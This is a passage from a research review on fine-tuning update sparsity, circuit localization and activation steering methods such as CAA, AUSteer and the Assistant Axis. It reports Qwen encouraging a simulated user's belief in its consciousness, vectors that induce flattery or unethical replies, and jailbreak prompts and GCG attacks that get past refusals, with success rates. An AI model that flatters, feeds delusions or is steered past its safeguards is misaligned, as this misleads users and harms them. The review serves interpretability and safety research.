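Rounding can't fully explain the sparsity, because the SFT models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined use the same format and almost all of their weights changed. The two explanations are compatible, since familiar text leads to small updates and the format turns many small updates into zeros. Altaf didn't set out to test RL sparsity, so it isn't clear how much of it would remain in a higher-precision comparison. Rounding might also explain some of the overlap between runs. Values in bf16 lie closer together near zero, so an update of a given size is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, whatever the task.

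### "Nearly full-rank" says little without a comparison

The RL updates also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, which seems to suggest a change spread over many directions. Altaf argues that such figures mean little without the same figure for random noise, because rank counts strong and weak directions equally.

Two correct measures of the same matrix can give very different numbers. For example, an update might have 100 directions, one of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1. Counting every direction with at least 1% of the top strength gives 100. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2.

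Real updates look somewhat like this example. In a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, an SFT update had 97% of the maximum rank by the count, and random noise had 99.6%. By stable rank, the update was at about 10% of the maximum and the noise at 44%. So the update consisted of a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. It was "nearly full-rank", but that description also fits random noise. Altaf found a similar pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion weights.

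A concentrated update also doesn't show that the new behaviour is stored in its few strong directions. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same answer pairs with the labels swapped in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. The first model favoured the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, close to chance. Yet the stable ranks of the two updates were almost identical, at 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum, and their directions were about as similar as those from two runs on real preferences. The most concentrated update came from training on text with its words in scrambled order. In these small models, at least, concentration reflects the training process more than what the model learned.

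### The largest tenth of the changes

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to judge whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. They used evolution strategies, which make many copies of a model with small random changes to every weight, score the copies, and move the weights towards the better ones. They measured self-knowledge as

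d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is how often the model claimed to know the answer when its answer was correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often it made that claim when its answer was wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means the model's claims carry no information about whether its answers are correct.

Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.20 to 0.93. Park and colleagues then sorted the weight changes by size and added only the largest ones to the original model. Adding the largest 10% raised the score to 0.75, recovering about three quarters of the gain, and adding the largest 40% recovered all of it. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may contain a specialised subnetwork for this kind of self-knowledge.

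That suggestion goes well beyond the result. A tenth of this model is about 150 million weights, and the largest changes make up a big part of the edit. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest tenth would account for about 44% of the sum of their squares even if no weight had a special role. Evolution strategies make something like a bell curve likely, since each weight's change is a weighted average of random perturbations. Rios and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues (2024), who found that randomly dropping up to 99% of the changes from fine-tuning had little effect on performance. The patching result is good evidence that most of the small changes were dispensable, which is useful for anyone who wants a smaller file. It would support a specialised subnetwork only if the largest tenth were hard to replace with other changes of the same total size.

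### Does finding a location help with editing?

If a behaviour were stored in one place, edits there would probably work best. Research on factual knowledge has tested this. Causal tracing, a common way of locating a fact, scrambles the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". It then restores the original activation at one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, researchers infer that the fact passes through that layer or is stored nearby.

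*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. When the edit replaced an old fact with a new one, tracing didn't help in choosing which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing hadn't placed the fact. Tracing results were related to edit success in one variant of the editing task, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

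A likely reason is that tracing and editing change the model in different ways. Tracing restores information that the original model already uses, while an edit has to add new information to the residual stream, strongly enough to override the old. Later layers can use that new information wherever it was added. The attribution scores used for pruning avoid some of this mismatch because they estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero, which is what pruning then does.

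The location of a behaviour within a model can also change during fine-tuning. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reviews later work on circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that are sufficient for a behaviour. In some of these studies, fine-tuning preserved what a circuit did but changed which attention heads took part. Others found several different circuits that explained the same behaviour equally well. A circuit identified before fine-tuning may therefore be an unreliable guide for editing the model afterwards.

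### Training can make a behaviour more concentrated

Senthil Kumar's own experiments use training to shrink a behaviour's circuit, which raises a more basic problem for claims about storage. The method treats each attention head and MLP as a component, connected by an edge to every later component that can read its output. GPT-2 has 2,041 such edges and Qwen3-4B has 43,993. Closing an edge means replacing the signal it carries with the corresponding signal from a similar prompt that has a different correct answer.

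In each round, the method ranks the open edges by estimated effect and closes the weakest 30%. It then trains a LoRA to make the reduced network reproduce the original model's output probabilities. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the behaviour falls by no more than five percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

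Senthil Kumar applied this to four simple behaviours in eight models. One was indirect object identification, such as completing "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with "Anna". In 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, the resulting circuit had fewer edges than the one the best published search method found in the unchanged model, and on average it was about an eighth of the size. When Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without training the LoRA, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4, so better searching doesn't explain the difference.

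The trained models relied on their small circuits. Removing the whole circuit for indirect object identification cut median accuracy from 99% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. On two other behaviours, removing the circuit cut accuracy from 100% to zero, compared with 96% and 97% after random removal. This is strong evidence that each behaviour depended on a handful of connections in the trained models, but the original models used many more.

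Nearly all the edges that the training kept had already ranked highly in the original model, so it seems to have made a few existing connections sufficient where the model had previously relied on more. The effect was specific to the trained behaviour, as the other three became no easier to locate. But the experiments cover only short, simple behaviours in models of up to 4 billion weights. Few edges also doesn't mean few weights, because each component contains many weights and the LoRA can change weights throughout the network.

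Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar but milder effect. Standard SFT with LoRA left the circuits about half as large as in the unchanged models. This helps explain why Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful responses from other abilities only in models with enough safety training. The training may have concentrated behaviour that was previously more diffuse. If so, the small set of weights they found is evidence about safety-trained models rather than language models in general.

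### Needed, enough to change, or exclusive

Zeroing weights gives the best evidence here that a model needs them, but a small drop in performance supports only a weak claim. Zeroing can also miss weights that the model normally uses. For example, GPT-2 has backup attention heads for indirect object identification that mainly take over when the primary heads are removed, so removing a primary head might change little even though the intact model relies on it.

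Successful training and patching show only that changing a set of weights is enough to change the behaviour without changing the rest of the network, though that is often all an engineer needs.

A behaviour is stored only in a few weights if no other weights can support it and those weights do little else. Researchers can partly check the first condition in small circuits. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits with at most 13 edges each, and found that 11 had no smaller subset that still worked. This shows that those 11 circuits had no unnecessary edges, but it doesn't rule out a second circuit elsewhere in the model. Earlier researchers had assigned 26 heads in GPT-2 roles in indirect object identification, but the condensed circuit used only 17 of them, along with seven others. The sycophancy weights fail the second condition, because zeroing them also made the models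 less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources.

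## How is a steering vector made and applied?

The effect of a sparse edit depends on which weights the researcher changes, while the effect of steering depends on which contrasting inputs they use and on where and how strongly they add the vector.

### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which makes a vector from just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference:

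v = h₊ − h₋

Here h₊ comes from the prompt with the desired property and h₋ from one with the opposite property. When the model later processes a user's prompt, the method adds αv at the same layer, where α is the steering strength.

When the prompts are several tokens long, there is one difference per token. Turner and colleagues added these differences to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at its first token. The change affects the rest of the text because attention heads at later tokens read from the altered ones. In one demonstration, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector added, it wrote a declaration of love.

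A single pair captures every difference between the two prompts, including quirks of their wording. Turner and colleagues say that they tried pairs until they found ones that worked, and for each demonstration they picked the most compelling of three completions. The demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of how often a new pair would work.

### Averaging over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Later work usually cites the paper's 2024 conference version, which lists Panickssery under the surname Rimsky.

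Each contrast pair in Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) uses one question with two answer options. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The method reads the activations at that letter, at one layer L, and averages the differences over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

where pᵢ is the question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the two letters, and a( ) is the activation at layer L. While the model writes its reply, CAA adds αv at layer L to every token after the user's prompt.

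By the time the model processes the answer letter "A", it has read the question and the options, so its activations can reflect what "A" stands for, including whether that answer is sycophantic. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after a sycophantic letter, it typically justified that answer, even where it would normally have disagreed with the user.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers per token instead of 4,096, and that there are two contrast pairs for sycophancy.

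| | Sycophantic answer | Opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair one | (1.0, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.1, −0.2) |
| Pair two | (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.2) |
| Average | (0.9, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.1, 0.25, 0.35) | (0.8, 0, −0.2) |

The steering vector is (0.8, 0, −0.2). The two differences point in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 0.67/0.69, or about 0.97. A value of 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

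To make the model less sycophantic, the strength has to be negative. At α = −0.5, the activation (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) becomes

(0.4, 0.5, 0.2) − 0.5 × (0.8, 0, −0.2) = (0, 0.5, 0.3).

The first number falls, the third rises slightly, and the second stays the same because the two pairs had opposite differences there, which cancelled.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The difference for each pair has three parts: the behaviour itself, anything else that differs in the same way in every pair, and whatever is specific to that pair. Averaging shrinks the third part but leaves the first two at full size, however many pairs are used. If the pair-specific parts are independent, their typical size in the average is divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so 400 pairs reduce it to about a twentieth.

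In the example, the third number fell by 0.2 in both pairs. That drop could be part of sycophancy, or the sycophantic answers could have happened to be shorter or in a different format. The arithmetic doesn't show which, and collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The only remedy is to choose pairs in which the unwanted trait varies independently of sycophancy. This is easy for answer letters, because the difference between them cancels if the sycophantic answer is "A" in half the pairs and "B" in the other half. Length and tone are harder to balance, particularly if sycophantic replies tend to be longer or warmer.

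In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the letters aren't balanced. They used descriptions of social situations in which an action was taboo, normal or expected. During extraction, "A" always stood for taboo, "B" for normal and "C" for expected. They then kept the vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the opposite one by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With the letters reassigned in five other ways, steering still raised the relative log-probability of the original target letter, by 3.00 to 4.13. The effect on the answer with the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so under some assignments steering made that answer less likely, which a test using only the original letters would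 not have shown.

Gao and colleagues isolated the component of the vector that most directly affects the choice between letters. It had 15% of the vector's squared length but accounted for 96% of the letter effect. The effect almost vanished when they read the activations at the end of the situation's description, before the model had seen any answer options. But taking out the letter component didn't make the vector follow the meaning any better, so removing an unwanted component doesn't necessarily produce a good vector.

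The problem varies by dataset and model. On another dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. Qwen's vectors also followed the meaning more closely than those of the three other models. Fixed letters are the worst case, and CAA's own question sets balance the letters, at least as later researchers have used them.

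### Which tokens to read, and which to change

Reading activations at the answer letter works only for multiple-choice pairs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) makes pairs from free text by giving a model the same question twice, once with a system prompt asking for the behaviour and once with one asking for its opposite. It compares three ways of reading the activations: averaging over every token of the reply, using only the reply's last token, or using the last token of the prompt.

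They tested these on five behaviours in three models and had another model score how much each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 1. Without steering, the scores averaged about 0.35. At the best layer for each behaviour and model, they averaged about 0.95 for vectors read just before the reply, 0.89 for vectors averaged over the reply and 0.71 for vectors read at its last token. The last-token vectors may have done worse because the activations there mostly concern how to end the text, even though they can draw on the whole reply.

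A vector read just before the reply may include features of the system prompts' wording as well as the behaviour they ask for, because the two prompts differ in the same way in every pair.

Researchers also differ on where to add the vector. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a version of CAA that adds it at every token position, while CAA itself adds it only after the user's prompt. Shapira and colleagues added it only at the prompt's last token in their sycophancy experiments, which may be one reason their steering had little effect. Steering more tokens has a stronger effect, but Panickssery and colleagues think it also limits how large the vector can be at each token before the text deteriorates. They suggest that adding a larger vector at a few well-chosen tokens might work better.

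### Adding, removing and capping

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a major limitation of CAA. The method adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the strength.

The alternatives first measure how much of the vector an activation h already contains:

s = (h · v) / (v · v)

For the activation (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), this is 0.28/0.68, or 0.41, so the activation contains 0.41 copies of v. For (0.1, 0.5, 0.3), it is only 0.03. The methods below all still add a multiple of v, but most choose it separately for each token.

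| Method | Multiple of v added | Result for (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | Result for (0.1, 0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | −0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.5, 0.4) |
| Remove the component by projection | −s | (0.07, 0.5, 0.28) | (0.08, 0.5, 0.31) |
| Cap s at 0.3 | 0.3 − s if s exceeds 0.3, otherwise 0 | (0.31, 0.5, 0.22) | unchanged |
| Steer only if s exceeds 0.2 | −0.5 or 0 | (0, 0.5, 0.3) | unchanged |

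Adding a constant pushes the second activation far past zero, to s = −0.47, although its s was already close to zero. Projection sets s to exactly zero, so it needs no strength setting. However, it can only remove a behaviour, and it assumes that s = 0 means the behaviour is absent. This is roughly true in the worked example, where the non-sycophantic answers average 0.01. But if ordinary, non-sycophantic text in a real model had an average s of 3, projection would push every token well outside the normal range. Setting s to that average instead of zero would avoid this.

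Capping makes the smallest change. One would first record s over ordinary conversations to find its usual range, then bring s back into that range only at tokens where it falls outside. Most tokens would be unchanged, which should limit side effects. But a cap does nothing about behaviour that occurs within the usual range, and ordinary sycophancy might well occur there.

All the methods that adjust to s rely on it being a good measure of the behaviour, and there is some evidence that it is. Panickssery and colleagues found that their refusal vector matched the activations on phrases such as "I cannot help" and pointed away from the activations on phrases about hacking into an account. But Hundia and colleagues found that the sign of a similar measure didn't reliably show whether a free-text reply had the behaviour, so a cap or a switch could easily act on the wrong tokens.

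Steering vectors can also be learned by training, like the ones Sinii and colleagues trained with RL, or taken from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Ostermann and colleagues describe both methods and cite a benchmark in which the sparse autoencoder features did worse than simple differences between averages.

### Steering at most 100 numbers

A CAA vector changes all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, whether or not they relate to the behaviour. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed AUSteer, which changes at most 100 numbers in the whole model, each a single dimension of the output of an attention head or MLP.

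To choose the dimensions, AUSteer counts how many contrast pairs have a higher value for the good example and how many have a lower one. Each dimension's score is the larger count divided by the number of pairs. In the worked example, the first dimension is higher for the sycophantic answer in both pairs and the third is lower in both, so each scores 1. The second is higher in one pair and lower in the other, so it scores 0.5, the lowest possible score unless there are ties. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so counting directions instead of averaging sizes makes scores comparable across layers. The method needs many pairs, because with only two, chance alone would give half of all dimensions a perfect score.

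AUSteer then scales each selected number instead of adding a constant:

x′ = x + γx

The factor γ is α times the dimension's score, with its sign flipped if the dimension is usually lower for the good example. In the worked example, α = −0.5 halves the first number and multiplies the third by 1.5, so (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

Scaling adapts to the input, since a dimension with a small activation changes only a little. But it can move a dimension in the wrong direction when activations are negative. Suppose a dimension is usually −0.3 for good examples and −0.5 for bad ones. Because the value is higher for good examples, the formula multiplies it by more than 1, which moves −0.3 towards −0.5.

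Feng and colleagues evaluated AUSteer on five tests, three of common-sense reasoning and reading and two of mathematics. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | AUSteer on heads | AUSteer on MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

AUSteer beat CAA in every case, but the two methods also differ in which part of the model they change and how they set the steering strength, so the table alone doesn't show that changing fewer numbers is better. Feng and colleagues' further tests on Gemma help separate these differences. Steering randomly chosen dimensions gave 79.1%, less than a point above the unsteered model, so the selection matters. Adding a constant to the selected dimensions instead of scaling them gave 82.1%, one point better than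 CAA. About a third of AUSteer's gain over the unsteered model therefore came from scaling.

They also steered single dimensions of one attention head in Llama and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose with some dimensions and fell with others. The best dimension raised it from 70.5% to 74.5%, slightly more than the 73.7% from steering the whole head with an earlier method. Some of that lead may be luck, because this dimension was the best of about 32 they tried.

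Scaling just one of a head's 128 numbers can shift all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, because the model multiplies the head's output by a weight matrix before adding it to the stream. The shift is along the direction given by one column of that matrix.

### Choosing the layer

Middle layers usually work best. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-weight version. The best layers were similar for all seven behaviours they tested.

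In the early layers, the model's activations may not yet represent what the text means. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of their contrast pairs, the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the smaller model, this happened quite suddenly at layer 10. In the late layers, the model may already have used the information. A vector made at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

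The best layer also depends on the strength. The residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it, so a vector of a given length changes it proportionally less in later layers. CAA vectors also grow, because they come from the activations at each layer, but not necessarily at the same rate. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using strengths of 1 and −1, then tried other strengths at that layer. They note that another layer might have done better at a different strength.

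The best layer can also depend on what the vector represents. Turner and colleagues found that a vector about weddings already steered GPT-2-XL when applied at the first layer, and worked best at layer 6 of 48. Perhaps a model needs fewer layers to recognise a topic, which often depends on single words, than a behaviour such as sycophancy.

### Choosing the strength

Steering strengths aren't comparable between studies, because they multiply vectors of different lengths. Turner and colleagues usually searched strengths between 3 and 20, while Hundia and colleagues tried 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for their seven behaviours the same length so that strengths would be comparable across those behaviours.

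Steering has no effect if the strength is too low and makes the text incoherent if it is too high. A modern transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP part, so adding a very large vector shrinks everything else in the stream. At a strength of 10, the activation in the worked example becomes (8.4, 0.5, −1.8), which points almost exactly along the steering vector. Rescaling then reduces the 0.5 to nearly zero, and later layers lose nearly all the information it carried about the text. At even higher strengths, the next layer would receive almost the same input for every token.

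Feng and colleagues saw something similar when they scaled a single dimension of an attention head by larger and larger factors. The model's output probabilities settled towards a fixed pattern that depended on the dimension.

Fluency can suffer well before that point. Turner and colleagues measured it with perplexity, here a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. When they steered film reviews from positive to negative, perplexity rose from 9.0 to 24.2 for OPT and from 5.8 to 8.6 for Llama 3. Panickssery and colleagues also found that large strengths made free-text answers worse, according to human readers and GPT-4, so they limited the strength.

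Broken text can also make steering look more successful than it is. Hundia and colleagues note that an automatic judge may score nonsense as hallucination, so a search for the strongest hallucination vector could select one that only makes the model write nonsense. They had the judge rate fluency separately and rejected any combination of layer and strength that gave more than 3 non-fluent replies out of 32. With most combinations, either very few replies were broken or a large majority were, which suggests that fluency often collapses suddenly as the strength rises.

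### Searching fewer layers

Hundia and colleagues considered 22 layers and five strengths. Trying every combination would take 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model, and a person or an automated grader would have to score all the replies. The team narrowed the search by ranking the layers before doing any steering.

The ranking uses a measure of how well the two kinds of example separate along the steering vector. For each layer, it takes the value of s for every training example and calculates

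d′ = |mean of s for positive examples − mean for negative examples| / √(average of the two variances).

In the worked example, the means are 1.01 and 0.01, and the values in each group typically lie 0.13 from their mean, so d′ is about 7.6. A layer where the two groups overlapped heavily would have a d′ below 1. Calculating d′ requires no further runs of the model, because it uses the activations already collected to make the vectors.

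Hundia and colleagues then tried all five strengths at only the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs, or at the top three layers, which takes 15. The table shows how much of the full search's improvement each smaller search recovered, as a median across five behaviours in three models.

| How they made the vector | 5 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, read at the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
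| Free text, averaged over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, read just before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, read at the reply's last token | 33% | 90% |

Doing 15 runs instead of 110 cuts the number of runs by 86% and usually lowers the score very little, but some of the losses are much larger than the medians suggest. With vectors read just before the reply, the top three layers gave Llama a hallucination score of 0.60, while the best layer gave 0.97. The test sets were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts per behaviour, so a difference of a few points could easily be noise.

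The paper compares d′ with the full search but not with a simpler rule, such as always trying three layers near the middle. Panickssery and colleagues found that the best layers were similar for all their behaviours, so such a rule might also work quite well. The reduced search shows that most of the 110 runs were unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that d′ is the best way to choose which to skip.

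## Which behaviours has steering changed, and by how much?

Researchers test steering with multiple-choice questions, where they compare the probabilities of fixed answers, or with free text, where they grade the model's replies. A steering vector can make answer "A" more likely than "B" without changing how the model writes in ordinary conversation, so success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on the other.

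In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues used CAA to shift seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in two sizes of Llama 2, and tested it with multiple-choice questions and free text. The same year, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention, which steers selected attention heads to make a model's answers more truthful. These early methods needed matched examples for each behaviour, so they covered only a few at a time. Newer studies generate the examples automatically, cover up to a thousand concepts and mostly test free text.

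### Vectors made from a description of a trait

In 2025, Anthropic developed persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of the trait. An automated procedure then collects contrasting replies and makes the vector from them in the usual way.

Anthropic tested persona vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, adding the "evil" vector led to unethical replies, the sycophancy vector to excessive flattery, and the hallucination vector to a made-up recipe for Martian soup. The method also worked for politeness, humour and apathy. These examples show the kinds of changes steering can produce, but not how often they occur.

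Flattery also differs from the factual deference that Shapira and colleagues tried to steer, so a vector that controls flattery may not reduce wrong answers caused by deference.

Subtracting a persona vector from a model after training can counteract an unwanted trait, but The Decoder reports that it made the model less capable. Anthropic's alternative, preventative steering, adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This kept the model's behaviour good with little or no loss on MMLU.

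Adding a trait's steering vector during training can keep the model from learning the trait, because it weakens the gradient towards it. Suppose the training examples contain so much flattery that the model would fit them best by moving its activations two units towards sycophancy. Normally, training would change the weights to produce that shift. If the steering vector already supplies the two units, changing the weights in this way no longer lowers the loss much, so the gradient in that direction is smaller. Removing the vector after training then removes most of the shift. However, someone has to anticipate the trait, and training could still produce the same behaviour in a way that the vector doesn't cover.

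Persona vectors can also help find harmful training data, without any steering. Anthropic measured how strongly training examples activated the vectors and found some examples that promoted evil, sycophancy or hallucination, though neither people nor a language-model judge had noticed a problem with them.

### Moving a model away from its usual character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a broader direction that separates a chat model's usual helpful character from the others it can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and a list of 275 characters, from editors and lawyers to ghosts and jesters. For each character, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the model had played the part, then averaged the activations over the replies that passed.

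Lu's team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and characters such as reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the model's default replies. The team defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation for default replies minus the average for all the characters.

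To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues told the models to play one of 50 roles and then asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, a model told to be a lawyer would usually offer legal advice but still describe itself as a language model. Models steered away from the Assistant end were more likely to take on the role completely. Qwen, for example, described itself as an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama took on both about equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

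Another test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of questions were asked directly. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

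### Raising only the low values

The team's main intervention was a form of activation capping that works as a floor, not a ceiling:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed for an activation along that axis. If τ is 5 and the activation's value is 2, the formula adds 3v, which raises the value to 5. If the value is 7, nothing changes.

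Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But if jailbreaks work 65% to 88% of the time, a 60% reduction still leaves them working 26% to 35% of the time. The team chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same evaluations, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

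The chosen threshold was close to the average value for the Assistant's ordinary replies, so many ordinary tokens must fall below it. Capping probably changes these tokens slightly even when nothing is wrong. This could be a bigger problem in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set using English don't transfer. If a model's normal replies in some language lie below the English threshold, capping will keep pushing them up.

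Models can also give harmful replies without a deliberate jailbreak. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one conversation, a simulated user became increasingly convinced that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. When the team replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen was more cautious and no longer encouraged the delusion. There were only a few such case studies, so they are weaker evidence than the jailbreak tests.

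### Hundreds of concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a much wider range of concepts, 512 in five classes, in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples from each class: fears (marriage, buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for a place (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace).

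To make a vector for fear of marriage, the method gives the model a few hundred short statements to comment on. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. A predictive model called a recursive feature machine then learns to tell the two halves apart from their activations. If f(h) is its prediction for activation h, the method calculates

M = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

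where ∇f is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activation. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction in which a small change in the activations affects the prediction most. The method makes a separate vector for each layer and adds them at nearly all layers. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, making the vectors for one concept takes less than a minute on a single A100 processor.

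The success rate depends heavily on which token the activations are read from. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with the same 512 concepts and varied only that token. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The table shows the percentage of concepts steered successfully in free text, as judged by GPT-4o.

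| Token read | Fears | Fondness for a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen for each layer | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

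The original study used the closing marker, which steered nearly all the moods but only about a tenth of the fears. The opening marker steered three quarters of the fears. A failed steering attempt with one token is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for the concept.

In the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token separately for each layer, using the one that attended most to the instruction at the start of the prompt. They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention to the instruction, because the original method treats every prompt with the instruction as an equally good example of the concept. Telling a model to act afraid of snakes, for example, should affect its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than its answer to "What color is the sky?" The complete method steered about 95% of the concepts.

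These rates are somewhat inflated because the evaluation uses the best steering strength for each question, while a user would normally have to fix one strength in advance.

### Are larger models easier to steer?

Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were more steerable. But Llama-3.1-8B's success rate ranged from 27% to 78% depending on how they chose the token, so a difference between two models could partly reflect how well the extraction method suits each one. Newer models also differ from older ones in training data and chat format, not just size.

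*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares model sizes more cleanly, using the Pythia family of similar models. It classified 5 of 23 groups of concepts as steerable in the 160-million-weight model and 9 in the 6.9-billion-weight one. The average effect on the probability of the target word also rose about 3.4-fold. Both measures levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. The classification is based on a score that predicts steering success, rather than on steering itself, and single words are a much narrower test than free text. Still, the results support some effect of size, at least among small models.

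*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that steering succeeded substantially less often for superficial features, such as emoji use and punctuation, than for more abstract concepts. Perhaps this is because punctuation has to appear at particular points in a sentence, while steering usually adds the same vector at every token.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) extends the range to 1,036 pairs of concepts related to AI safety, with vectors made from more than two million matched stories in five languages. The vectors detected their concepts in ordinary chats and web text, which are quite unlike the stories. GCG attacks use an automated search to find text that gets past a model's refusals. Steering against some of the vectors suppressed harmful replies to these attacks without making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

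### Emotion vectors in a commercial model

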